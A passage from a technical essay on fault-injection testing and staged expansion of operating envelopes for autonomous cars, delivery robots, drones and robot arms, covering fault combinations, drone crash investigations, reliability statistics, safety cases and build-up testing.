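| Time to detect the fault | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |
| Time to reach a safe state | 15 s | 11 s |
| Quality of the safe state | Entirely outside the traffic lane | 20 cm still in the lane |
| Override | Obeys a remote stop within 1 s, at any point in the manoeuvre | 0.6 s |
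| Time to recover | 30 min, with no movement until staff release the car | 24 min |

The car fails this test, although four of the five results are good. If the team had not set the limits beforehand, they would be tempted to decide afterwards that 20 centimetres did not matter. The team also has to test the override while the fault is present, because the fault may disable the stop command too.

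A badly chosen test can give the wrong verdict. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false rejection, where the test requires something the car could never do, from false acceptance, where almost any behaviour would pass. Suppose a tester limits a car's braking to 2 m/s² at 50 km/h and puts an obstacle 40 metres ahead. The car needs 48 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly, so it cannot pass by braking alone. In contrast, a car that loses its left-hand camera on an empty straight road will probably pass even if it never detects the fault.

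Testers need to include mild and intermediate versions of each fault, even though testing only the most severe would save time, because a car that can handle the severe version may not handle the milder ones. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving programs without faults and found that most of them could pass a hard test and still fail an easier one. Faults are unlikely to make such programs more consistent.

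### Combinations of faults

Every fault added to a list doubles the number of combinations. Twenty faults that are each present or absent have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Yuan and Kurdahi allow 12 minutes for each run on their bench, so testing all of them would take 24 years.

Pairwise testing relies on the observation that many software failures need only one condition, or two together. Twenty faults make only 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and software testers can cover every present/absent combination of every pair in eight runs, since one run covers many pairs at once. But most of those runs would have about eleven faults present, and a car with eleven faults will stop, so the team would learn almost nothing about any particular pair.

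It is better to give each pair of faults its own run. Adding the 20 single-fault runs and one fault-free run for comparison brings the total to 211 runs, or about 42 hours on the bench.

Pairwise testing misses failures that need three faults. Suppose a robotaxi's main computer fails and the backup takes over. If its forward lidar then fails, the backup stops the car and sends remote staff a request to move it. If the radio link is down as well, the car stays where it is, perhaps on a tram line. Any two of these faults might be manageable.

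Three faults at once are rare in a single car but not in a large fleet. If each of the twenty faults is present 0.2 percent of the time, independently of the others, a car has three faults about nine millionths of the time. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each run ten hours a day would spend a combined 100 hours or so a year in that condition. Testing all 1,140 combinations of three faults would take 228 hours on the bench, and some teams have that much time.

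The order and severity of faults also matter. A lidar failure just before the backup computer takes over may have a different result from one just after. *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* (2026) gives each joint of a robot arm a health value between 0 (locked) and 1 (healthy). With eleven steps on that scale, an arm with seven joints has more than 19 million possible combinations of health values.

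Testers can supplement the pairs with groups of faults that share a cause. For each connector, power supply or mobile network, they list everything that depends on it and disable all of it together. Twenty shared causes add only twenty runs, and these groups are much more likely to occur than random groups of the same size. There is little research on such combinations, according to Possenti and colleagues, who know of no systematic catalogue of them for sensors.

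### Searching for the worst moment

The effect of a fault also depends on when it happens. If a car needs 15 metres to stop and has 40 metres of clear road, half a second of unwanted acceleration is usually harmless. With 16 metres of clear road, the same fault could cause a crash. Faults injected at random moments mostly occur when they would do no harm.

DriveFI, a tool described in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), was an early attempt to automatically find the moments when a fault would be dangerous. It combines the physics of the car's motion with a statistical model of how errors spread through the driving software. For each recorded moment, the model estimates how a particular fault would have changed the car's stopping distance, ahead and to the side. The tool then injects the faults most likely to leave the car without enough room to stop.

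Suppose one in 10,000 combinations of fault and moment is dangerous. In that case, 1,000 random runs have only about a 10 percent chance of finding one. If a guided search raises the rate to one in 20, the same number of runs finds about 50. But the team can't conclude that 5 percent of faults are dangerous, because the search targets the worst cases. The team needs a separate random sample to estimate how often the fallback fails.

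More recently, Yuan and Kurdahi also automated the writing of tests by fine-tuning a language model to turn an ordinary driving scenario and a fault description into a program the simulator can run. About 89 percent of its test programs ran successfully, compared with 55 percent for an untuned model on its first attempt. They estimate that preparing tests for 20 types of fault would take about three hours instead of 240. The 1,000 runs would still take 200 hours on the bench, so choosing the right runs becomes more important.

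### Learned robot controllers

Many newer robot arms use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and the best models complete more than 95 percent of them.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the scenes in seven ways, including lighting, camera position and the robot's starting position. Moderate changes cut success from 95 percent to below 30 percent. The type of change matters a great deal. One model, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), lost only 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed, but a different camera position cut its success from about 89 percent to 9.8 percent. A bumped camera mount would be a serious fault for such a robot, even though the images still look fine.

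#### Black and frozen cameras

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, with a camera that goes black and with one that keeps sending the same image. When the camera on the robot's wrist went black at the start of a task, π0.5 still succeeded in 21 percent of attempts and never pressed on anything with a sustained force above 100 newtons. When the image froze, π0.5 never succeeded, and it pressed that hard in 36 percent of attempts. It also knocked other objects out of place in 43 percent of attempts, compared with 5 percent when the camera was black.

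After the wrist image froze, the arm's commands stayed almost identical to normal ones for about a second. By two and a half seconds, their direction was almost unrelated to the normal direction. To stop the arm while its movements were still normal, a monitor would have to act within about a second. It could detect the freeze within a few frames, because two consecutive images from a real camera almost never match in every pixel.

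If the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, though, the robot dropped the object more often when the image was black than when it was frozen. With a black image, π0.5 dropped the object in 29 percent of attempts without sensors for the arm's own position and 4 percent with them.

#### Damaged joints

Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked one joint at a time on a simulated arm with seven joints. The average success rate of π0.5 fell from 96.6 to 48.4 percent. It fell to zero when the second joint from the base was locked, but only to 87 percent when the sixth was locked. Very stiff joints also caused many failures, even though the arm could still reach everything it needed.

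They also unlocked the joint partway through the task. The longer it had been locked, the less often the robot succeeded afterwards, because the arm had drifted into positions unlike those in its training. A robot that has just recovered from a fault should therefore return to a position covered by its training before continuing.

Adding a network that estimates the fault and corrects the arm's movements raised average success with a locked joint from 48.4 to 55.2 percent. *CAPABLE* (2026) takes a similar approach and tests it on joints whose failures were left out of training, because there are too many possible faults to train on them all.

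Success rates alone are a poor measure of safety. A robot that detects a locked joint, stops and calls for help would score zero on LIBERO, even though this may be the best response. Suh and colleagues found that training a model with black images sometimes raised its success rate but also made it hit other objects more often. Testers therefore also need to measure force, contact and dropped objects, and to test the robot with the monitor and fallback it will have when finished.

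### Amazon's drone crashes

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes two crashes at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. An MK30 drone returning to its landing pad after a practice delivery switched off its motors at a height of 66 metres and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 56 metres. Nobody was hurt in either crash.

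The drones' software had wrongly registered them as being on the ground, where switching off the motors is correct. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the investigators' finding that the probable cause of one crash was a false altitude reading from a recent software update. The NTSB gave the New York Post a similar explanation for both crashes, according to DroneDJ (2025).

Accounts differ on whether it was raining. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their lidar more prone to errors caused by rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* states that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. Both accounts attribute the false altitude to the software update.

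#### The missing switches

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that the ground pushes in when the drone lands. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Three people told Bloomberg that the MK30 lacked a backup sensor that might have prevented the crashes.

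Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented an accident. It said it had found ways to replicate the switches and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors. It also said it now used several sensor inputs so that one false lidar reading could not cause a crash, but it declined to describe how they work.

If the description of the old voting rule is correct, the switches would probably have helped. A lidar that wrongly reported a landing would have been outvoted two to one, since neither rain nor a lidar update would press the metal prong on a switch. But Amazon didn't necessarily need to keep the switches, because another independent measurement of height, such as air pressure, could have provided the same check. The MK30 also drops its parcels from the air, so it has less need to detect the ground in a customer's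 garden.

The two injection tests that Amazon describes remove a motor or a computer. Neither covers a sensor that keeps sending readings but reports the wrong height. A tester could test for that fault by sending the landing software a height of zero while a simulated drone hovers at 60 metres. Amazon has not said whether it ran such a test before the December flights.

#### A crash while testing the fallback

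Another MK30 crashed at Pendleton on 21 February 2025, during a test of its emergency landing. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) explains that staff had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area and an employee then flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then took off again without a command, swung from side to side and crashed.

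The drone had no mechanical fault. The test combined an obstacle above with an obstacle below, and the drone's response to one led to a collision with the other. The test also shows why the team should keep measuring after the machine reaches its safe state. If the recording had ended when the drone came to rest, it would have missed the second take-off.

Accidents like these are one reason to use a closed site. Two more MK30s had collided there in September 2024 during tests with a failed engine, according to FLYING. Because a fault test can endanger nearby machines, testers should keep them well clear.

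### Failure paths in software

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends failure-path testing, which targets the sequences of events that could lead to a software error. Testers send invalid inputs, fill the memory, cut the network or make two programs use the same data at once. They then check that the software records the error, retries or switches to a fallback, and loses its functions gradually instead of crashing.

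A tester might fill the delivery robot's disk with old logs or send it an empty map. Another useful test is to have a remote worker tell the robot to proceed at the same instant someone presses its stop button. The robot should stop every time, whichever command arrives first.

The guidebook advises teams to automate these tests and repeat them after every code change. The MK30 crashes support this advice, since a drone that measured its height correctly before an update may not do so afterwards.

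The guidebook also acknowledges that complex systems have too many failure paths to map, and that some faults don't show up under test conditions. It gives no rule for how many paths are enough. Its list of failures comes from ordinary software engineering, so a test team still has to add physical faults such as worn brakes and muddy lenses.

### Fleet drills

Some failures appear only when hundreds of machines are involved. Internet companies face the same problem with servers, so their engineers deliberately switch off parts of a running service, a practice called chaos engineering. Netflix became known for a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers were available to fix whatever broke.

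A robotaxi company can adapt the method. It first states what it expects, for example that no car will wait more than 20 seconds for remote help if every traffic signal in one district fails. It then simulates the outage for ten empty cars on a closed site, and later for more cars at a quiet hour. Someone has the authority to stop the drill and a clear rule for when to do so, such as stopping if a real request goes unanswered for ten seconds.

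The drill has to reproduce how the cars behave while they wait. In the San Francisco blackout example, a test program that kept sending 300 requests a minute, even for cars already waiting, would build a backlog of 1,600 requests in ten minutes, which is more than the number of cars and more than twice the realistic figure of about 690.

Staff need rehearsals too. A manager can send half a shift home without warning, or ask the fire department to ring the emergency line at 3 am. If everyone expects the drill, they will respond faster than they would in a real emergency, just as people in takeover experiments respond faster when they know something is about to happen.

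Failure drills are riskier with autonomous cars than with an internet company's servers, because a stopped car can block an ambulance. A car company should therefore keep passengers out of early drills and warn the emergency services, even though this makes the drills less realistic. It also can't rehearse a citywide outage at full scale on public roads, so it has to combine smaller drills with simulation.

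### How closely simulated faults resemble real ones

Most fault-injection tools imitate symptoms. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit changes a recorded image or scan to look like the output of a faulty sensor, but doesn't model the water or worn parts that caused the fault. This is usually enough to test whether software can cope with a dark image, but a real leak might darken the image, slow the data and disable a neighboring sensor within a minute.

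Comparisons suggest that simulated faults are better for ranking dangers than for predicting failure rates. Suh and colleagues repeated some of their tests on a real arm, with ten attempts for each fault. Wrist-camera faults were again the worst, and every attempt with one failed. But with the other camera black, the real arm succeeded nine times out of ten, compared with 29 percent of the time in simulation. The tasks were different, which may explain part of the gap. The real arm also did not consistently move closer to its joint limits when an image froze.

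Simulated tests can also leave out what people would experience. Boeing's engineers reproduced the tail movement that a failed sensor could cause on the 737 MAX, but not the alerts that the same failure would set off.

A team can check its simulated faults against a few real ones by keeping broken parts from the workshop and fitting them to a test machine, or by replaying the data a sensor recorded as it failed. If a monitor detects a simulated fault in 0.2 seconds but needs 2 seconds for the real one, the team should correct the simulation before relying on its other results.

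Testing with realistic faults doesn't show how often each fault will occur in service. Suppose the fallback fails after 1 percent of lost-sensor faults and 40 percent of plausible but wrong readings. If wrong readings make up 5 percent of faults and lost sensors make up the rest, the fallback fails about 3 percent of the time. If wrong readings make up 30 percent, it fails almost 13 percent of the time. Service records probably understate the share of wrong readings, because those that no monitor detects aren't logged as faults.

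## How much evidence a wider envelope needs

A fallback that has passed 50 fault tests in a row could still fail nearly 6 percent of the time. Before an operator adds night work or another hundred machines, someone has to decide how many tests in a row the fallback must pass, based on how rare failures have to be.

### Counting clean trials

If a fallback fails with probability q each time, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The team chooses the highest q it can accept, then runs enough trials that a fallback that bad would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence. For any confidence level C, the number of trials is

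n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − q)

At 95 percent confidence, 299 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 percent, and 2,995 support one below 0.1 percent. The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure-rate limit, written as a decimal.

If one trial fails, the team needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the 1 percent limit, and if two fail, it needs 628. Before testing starts, the team has to choose how many failures it will allow. If engineers change the software to fix a failure, they have a new system, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

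To be likely to pass the test, a fallback also has to be much better than the limit the team hopes to demonstrate. A fallback that fails 0.5 percent of the time has half the failure rate allowed by the 1 percent limit, but only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Even one that fails 0.1 percent of the time will fail at least once in about a quarter of 299-trial runs.

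### When trials are not independent

Suppose the team tests a robot in 30 conditions, ten times each, and all 300 trials succeed. If the robot behaves the same way every time it meets a given condition, the nine repeats in each condition add no evidence. The team effectively has 30 trials, which support only a failure rate below 9.5 percent.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe several reasons why failures cluster. A machine can enter a situation its software handles badly and stay there for a while. A first failure can corrupt the software's memory and make the next one more likely. The weather can also keep getting worse. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless but sometimes dangerously optimistic.

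They also found that a spotless record sometimes justifies less confidence than one with some failures. A likely reason is that a few isolated failures suggest that failures don't come in long runs, whereas a spotless record leaves open the possibility that they do.

### From one machine to a fleet

The earlier harm formula also shows how fleet size changes the number of clean trials needed. In this example, each vehicle runs 5,000 hours a year and enters a degraded state once every 1,000 hours.

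| | 100 vehicles | 3,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded events a year | 500 | 15,000 |
| Failed fallbacks a year, if 1% fail | 5 | 150 |
| Failure rate that allows 5 a year | 1% | 0.033% |
| Clean trials needed to support that rate | 299 | 8,986 |

A fallback that was reliable enough for the small fleet is therefore 30 times too unreliable for the large one, even on the same streets in the same weather.

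In ordinary service, the small fleet would need 18 years to have 8,986 degraded events. The large fleet would have that many in about seven months, but if the true failure rate is 1 percent, about 90 fallbacks would fail in that time. With fault injection, a single hardware bench that takes 12 minutes per run could complete the same number of trials in 75 days. Each trial counts as much as a degraded event in service only if the trials are varied enough to be independent and the injected faults resemble those that occur in service.

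### The 275 million miles

The same arithmetic applies to road mileage. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles at the time.

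They also calculated that demonstrating a 20 percent lower death rate would take 11 billion miles of driving. They concluded that developers could not show their vehicles were safe through driving alone and needed other methods of testing.

Waymo's fleet has since caught up with the first figure, 275 million miles. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the four million miles a week Waymo had reported earlier, it would have passed 275 million about a week later.

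That milestone is weaker evidence than it may seem. The figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. The human death rate also includes motorways and motorcycles, whereas Waymo's comparison covers only cars on surface streets. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

It has driven enough to compare more common crashes. Some of the counts below are worked back from its published percentages.

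| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury in a collision from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but a fleet that averaged nine over the same distance would rarely have so few. The true reduction is therefore very probably at least 84 percent. Waymo adjusts the figures for human drivers to match the parts of each city where its cars drive. The crash reports and mileage are public, so outside researchers can check the results.

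The comparison shows that Waymo's cars have been involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. It covers five metropolitan areas with hardly any snow. It pools all the software releases so far, so it can't show whether the latest release is better or worse than the one before it.

### Rare failures inside a good average

A low average crash rate can hide a very high rate in a rare condition. Suppose a fleet normally has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is Waymo's overall rate, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Suppose also that the cars drive one mile in every thousand in a degraded state, where they crash 100 times as often per mile. Their injury crash rate in that state is about 18 times the human rate, but the fleet's overall rate is still 80 percent below the human rate, compared with 82 percent without the degraded miles.

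Some harm doesn't appear in crash figures. Waymo counts a crash only if something makes contact with its vehicle, because police crash data treat human drivers the same way. The count therefore includes a driver who runs into a stalled robotaxi but not two drivers who collide while swerving around it. The comparison also omits an ambulance delayed 40 minutes behind a stalled car, so the disruption in the San Francisco blackout was compatible with an excellent crash record.

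Fleet-wide failures also provide very few independent trials. The San Francisco blackout was one trial of how the fleet handles a citywide power cut, however many cars took part. A single trial without failures would have supported only a failure rate below 95 percent, and this one had failures. Another 100 million miles of ordinary driving would add almost no evidence about citywide power cuts.

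### Giving credit for other evidence

Counting trials or miles leaves out what engineers knew before testing. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge in a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates the prior as test results come in. But nobody knows enough about a new machine to justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the prior's shape strongly affects the conclusion.

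*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only what the evidence can support, for example 90 percent confidence that a fallback fails no more than once in 1,000 times. Many probability curves fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the least confidence after the tests. The result is a lower limit on confidence for all of them.

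When every trial succeeds, the worst curve has just two points. It puts the engineer's confidence, θ, on the target failure rate, ε, and all the remaining doubt barely above the highest acceptable rate, p. After n clean trials, confidence that the true rate is acceptable is at least

C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To be 95 percent confident that the fallback fails less than 1 percent of the time, the team needs 83 clean trials if it was already 90 percent confident that the fallback meets the one-in-1,000 target, and 569 if it was only 10 percent confident. The ordinary formula gives 299 in either case, but its "95 percent" is the chance that a fallback that fails 1 percent of the time or more would have failed during the test, not the probability that this fallback is good.

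For road deaths, Zhao and colleagues calculated that engineers who were already 90 percent sure their cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles of driving instead of the 275 million. Engineers who were only 10 percent sure beforehand would need 476 million.

The weak point is the justification for the 90 percent. Picking that figure because it makes the testing feasible adds no evidence that the system is safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem, which engineers can verify without relying on the learned driving software, could help justify the figure. This is another reason to keep the runtime monitor and backup controller simple.

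### Carrying evidence into a new envelope

Zhao and colleagues also considered a company that has driven 69 million miles in city A without a fatality and wants to start in city B. How many more miles without a fatality it needs depends on how sure it is that B is no more dangerous than A.

| Confidence that city B is no worse | Further clean miles needed in city B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
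| 80% | 170 million |

If the company is 99 percent confident that city B is no worse than city A, it needs 19 million miles of driving in B. At 80 percent confidence, B needs far more than the 69 million miles that were enough for A, because the company had strong grounds for expecting its cars to be safe in A but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse. In this case, a very long clean record in A can even increase the miles needed in B, because it also fits the possibility that A is exceptionally easy.

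*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. It assumes 80 percent prior confidence in the target for each season and 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse than winter. Under these assumptions, a thousand clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Added to 200 clean summer scenarios, the thousand winter ones raise confidence from 84.4 to 89.9 percent. Further winter driving adds less and less.

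Their example moves from harder conditions to easier ones, with 14 percent of scenarios adverse in winter and 9 percent in summer. An operator widening an envelope usually goes the other way, from dry roads to wet or from day to night, and can't plausibly claim that the new conditions are no worse. In Zhao and colleagues' model, when confidence in that claim is too low, the miles already driven guarantee no confidence at all about the new city.

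The old evidence still applies to the old conditions, however. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each situation instead of pooling all the mileage. Suppose clean trials in dry weather support a fallback failure rate below 0.033 percent, and the new envelope adds rain, which will account for a fifth of degraded events. Another 299 clean trials in rain would support a rate below 1 percent there. The combined limit is

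0.8 × 0.033% + 0.2 × 1% ≈ 0.23%

Rain accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that total, so more dry-weather tests would waste time. The confidence that both limits hold is at least 90 percent, slightly lower than for either limit alone.

### The safety case

None of these calculations alone can justify a wider envelope. A safety case combines them with the other evidence in a structured argument, which breaks a main claim, such as "these robots are acceptably safe at night", into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. The American standard UL 4600 provides a framework for examining such arguments for autonomous products. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the safety case under UL 4600 as a document that the company keeps updating with results from service.

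Part of a safety case for 100 delivery robots moving to night work could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| A robot enters a degraded state at most once per 1,000 hours | Service logs from supervised night trials | A higher rate in the first month |
| The fallback fails less than 1% of the time | 299 clean fault tests in varied night conditions | A failure in service, or a software change |
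| One event cannot strand more than ten robots | Analysis of shared causes; a fleet drill | A new shared supplier or server |
| Staff can stop and retrieve any robot within 30 minutes | Timed night drills | A larger fleet or fewer staff |

The last column matters because each claim depends on conditions that can change. If the operator triples the fleet, the 299 tests still support the 1 percent rate, but the number of failed fallbacks also triples and the retrieval drill is out of date.

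The logs must also be detailed enough to support the claims. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record how often a monitor was wrong but don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. In such a log, four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four needless stops or four missed pedestrians. Salako and Muhammad found that these data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

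Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a configuration is ready for release, and later uses its crash statistics to check that process. This order is sensible because those statistics arrive only after the public has taken the risk. *Test-centric safety assurance (2022)*, a talk on testing safety-critical systems, warns that neither accumulating miles nor deploying in phases makes it safe to test without a driver. A first month without a serious crash is weak reassurance, because a fleet that averages one such crash a year has a 92 percent chance of having none in any given month.

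A safety case has its own weakness, because the company writing it wants to conclude that the system is safe enough. An independent reviewer can look for hazards the company missed, but will also miss any that nobody has thought of.

### The cost of waiting

Gathering evidence takes time, and people keep crashing in the meantime. In its earlier update, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, if Waymo delayed doubling its mileage by three months, about eleven more of these crashes would happen, assuming the extra cars would have replaced human drivers on similar streets.

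RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes the best-known version of this argument, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, automated cars are introduced in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, improve to 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 by the same year. Kalra and Groves modelled 500 possible futures. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most.

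RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and said this had no influence on the report. In any case, the main reason for the result is easy to follow. Cars that arrive 20 years earlier have 20 more years to save lives and, in the model, to improve.

The argument is persuasive against waiting for near-perfection but weak against a few months of fault testing, much of which can be done while the existing fleet keeps working. The model also assumes we know the cars are 10 percent safer when they arrive. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, demonstrating even a 20 percent lower death rate would take more than 50 years at four million miles a week. This objection is weaker for Waymo on familiar streets, where its safety margin is much larger, but an operator entering a new envelope has no such record to rely on.

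Public trust also matters. A survey cited in Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) found that 13 percent of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle and 61 percent would be afraid to. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She suggested that the right time to introduce the cars is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". The damage can also spread to other companies, as it did when the permit freeze after the Wuhan stoppage held back those whose cars had not stopped.

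Some critics object that the people who bear the risk don't always benefit. A pedestrian or a patient in a delayed ambulance never agreed to take part in a trial. But pedestrians don't agree to the risks of human driving either, and Waymo's figures suggest they have gained more than most. The objection is stronger for a car that is only 10 percent safer, and stronger still for a pavement robot, which may not replace any dangerous driving.

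Correlated failures are the best reason for caution even when the average safety record is good. Suppose a faulty update made a fleet that drives four million miles a week crash 100 times as often as human drivers. It would cause about 12 serious-injury crashes in a day, enough to cancel out the number Waymo is estimated to prevent in three months. If the operator first tried the update on 50 of its 3,000 cars for a day, the expected number of serious-injury crashes that day would be 0.2. The trial would delay a good update to the other cars by one day.

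## Widening the envelope in stages

An operator that tries an update on 50 cars before sending it to 3,000 is using a simple form of what flight testers call build-up.

### The build-up method

A flight-test team begins by assuming that the system will fail. IO-Aero's *Flight Test* (2023) advises teams to plan each crewed test so that even a spectacular failure is safe, for instance by making sure the pilot can easily disconnect the system. Teams run a series of simulations before the first flight. In the air, they repeat the same steps:

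1. Change one condition, such as airspeed, by a small amount and keep the rest the same.
2. Write down what the instruments should show and how large an error is acceptable.
3. Fly in the new condition and compare the measurements with the prediction.
4. If they agree, move on. If they don't, stop until someone has explained the difference.

The team stops after a disagreement even if the aircraft was never in danger. Flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the passing air, can tear off a wing within seconds. Engineers guard against it by measuring damping, which is how quickly a vibration dies away. These figures are invented:

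| Airspeed | Predicted damping | Measured damping |
|---|---|---|
| 300 knots | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 320 knots | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 340 knots | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| 360 knots | 2.6% | Not flown |

The pilot would notice nothing wrong at 340 knots, but damping fell by 0.9 percentage points in one step and 1.5 in the next. If it falls by 2.1 in the step after, damping will be only 0.5 percent at 360 knots, where the team expected 2.6 percent.

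Scaled Composites' *Flight Testing* describes a similar cycle at the company, which builds experimental aircraft. Hashii and Thompson's *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer* describes how the US Air Force and NASA train engineers for high-risk envelope expansion.

Testers also go beyond the conditions of ordinary flights. Kitplanes' *The Envelope, Please* tells amateur aircraft builders to test at least beyond the conditions in which they plan to carry passengers. By the same rule, testers should confirm on a closed site that a delivery robot can stop safely from 1.8 m/s before it operates at 1.5 m/s in service.

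### Stages for a ground robot

A ground robot's envelope has more dimensions than speed and height. One possible sequence for the delivery robot is this:

| Stage | New condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ten robots on the pavements of one district, on dry days, at 1 m/s |
| 2 | Speed raised to 1.5 m/s |
| 3 | Night |
| 4 | Rain, by day only |
| 5 | Rain at night |
| 6 | Crowds, such as on match days |
| 7 | Twenty robots, then forty |
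| 8 | A second district |

Rain at night has its own stage because the combination can be more dangerous than either condition alone.

Each new driving condition also needs two steps, one with a supervisor walking behind the robot and one without. Removing the supervisor is itself a change, because supervisors' interventions hide failures. If a supervisor nudges a robot away from a kerb, nobody learns whether it would have fallen off. The team has to log every nudge and work out in simulation what would have happened without it.

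Predictions for a robot can be simple. Suppose the team expects ten robots to call for help 12 times on their first night out, and they call 30 times. Random variation around 12 is only about three or four calls either way, so even if staff answer every call and nobody gets hurt, the team has misunderstood something about how darkness affects the robots. It should find out what before also running them in rain.

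The method works less well for autonomous systems. Flutter damping usually changes smoothly enough for engineers to see a problem developing, but a neural network may recognise pedestrians at 400 lux and at 200 lux, then fail at 150 lux under orange street lamps. Small steps give less warning of such failures, so a robot team needs many varied tests at each stage as well as small steps between stages.

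### What a gate should contain

A gate is the decision whether to move from one stage to the next. Before the results come in, the people making that decision should write down what they need to see to approve the move.

The team needs to repeat the degraded-state tests in the new conditions. At night, finishing a crossing on cameras alone could be worse than stopping, so the team may have to choose a different safe state as well as rerun the test.

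Override and recovery also have to work in the wider envelope. If a robot will run at night, a passer-by must be able to find the stop button in the dark, and remote staff must be able to see a kerb on the night video. Somebody also has to fetch a broken robot at 2 am, when the workshop may be closed.

There should be enough support staff for the larger fleet, even when one fault stops every robot at once. If 60 stopped robots each need two minutes of remote help, the last one waits 28 minutes when four people are on duty and 10 minutes when ten are.

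Finally, the gate needs a written, numerical condition for going back. Suppose the safety case for night work assumes three degraded events a month across the fleet. The operator could commit to returning to daytime work after any month with eight or more. If the assumption is right, chance alone will trigger the rule about once in seven years. If the true rate is nine a month, the rule has a two-in-three chance of triggering in the first month and a 90 percent chance within two.

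### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora, whose trucks nobody can steer remotely, has widened its operating envelope in public since 2025. It began driverless runs on the motorway between Dallas and Houston on 27 April that year, according to Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* (2025). Some trips had a person in the back seat and others had nobody aboard. Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) gives the initial limits as daytime driving in clear weather.

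#### The observer returns

Within three weeks, Aurora had put an observer in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for this because the base vehicle had prototype parts. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson (2025), wrote that the observer would not operate the truck and that Aurora did not consider the change necessary for safety. He cited a safety case covering nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests.

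The software still did all the driving after the observer returned, so the operating envelope had not necessarily narrowed. But the observer's return showed that two companies could disagree about whether the same truck was ready to run with no one aboard. A gate should require the vehicle supplier's agreement, and Aurora would have done better to settle the matter before the launch.

#### Night, dust and rain

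Aurora added night driving in late July 2025, after about three months and more than 20,000 driverless miles in daylight. This is close to the standard build-up approach, because Aurora changed one condition on a road its trucks already drove.

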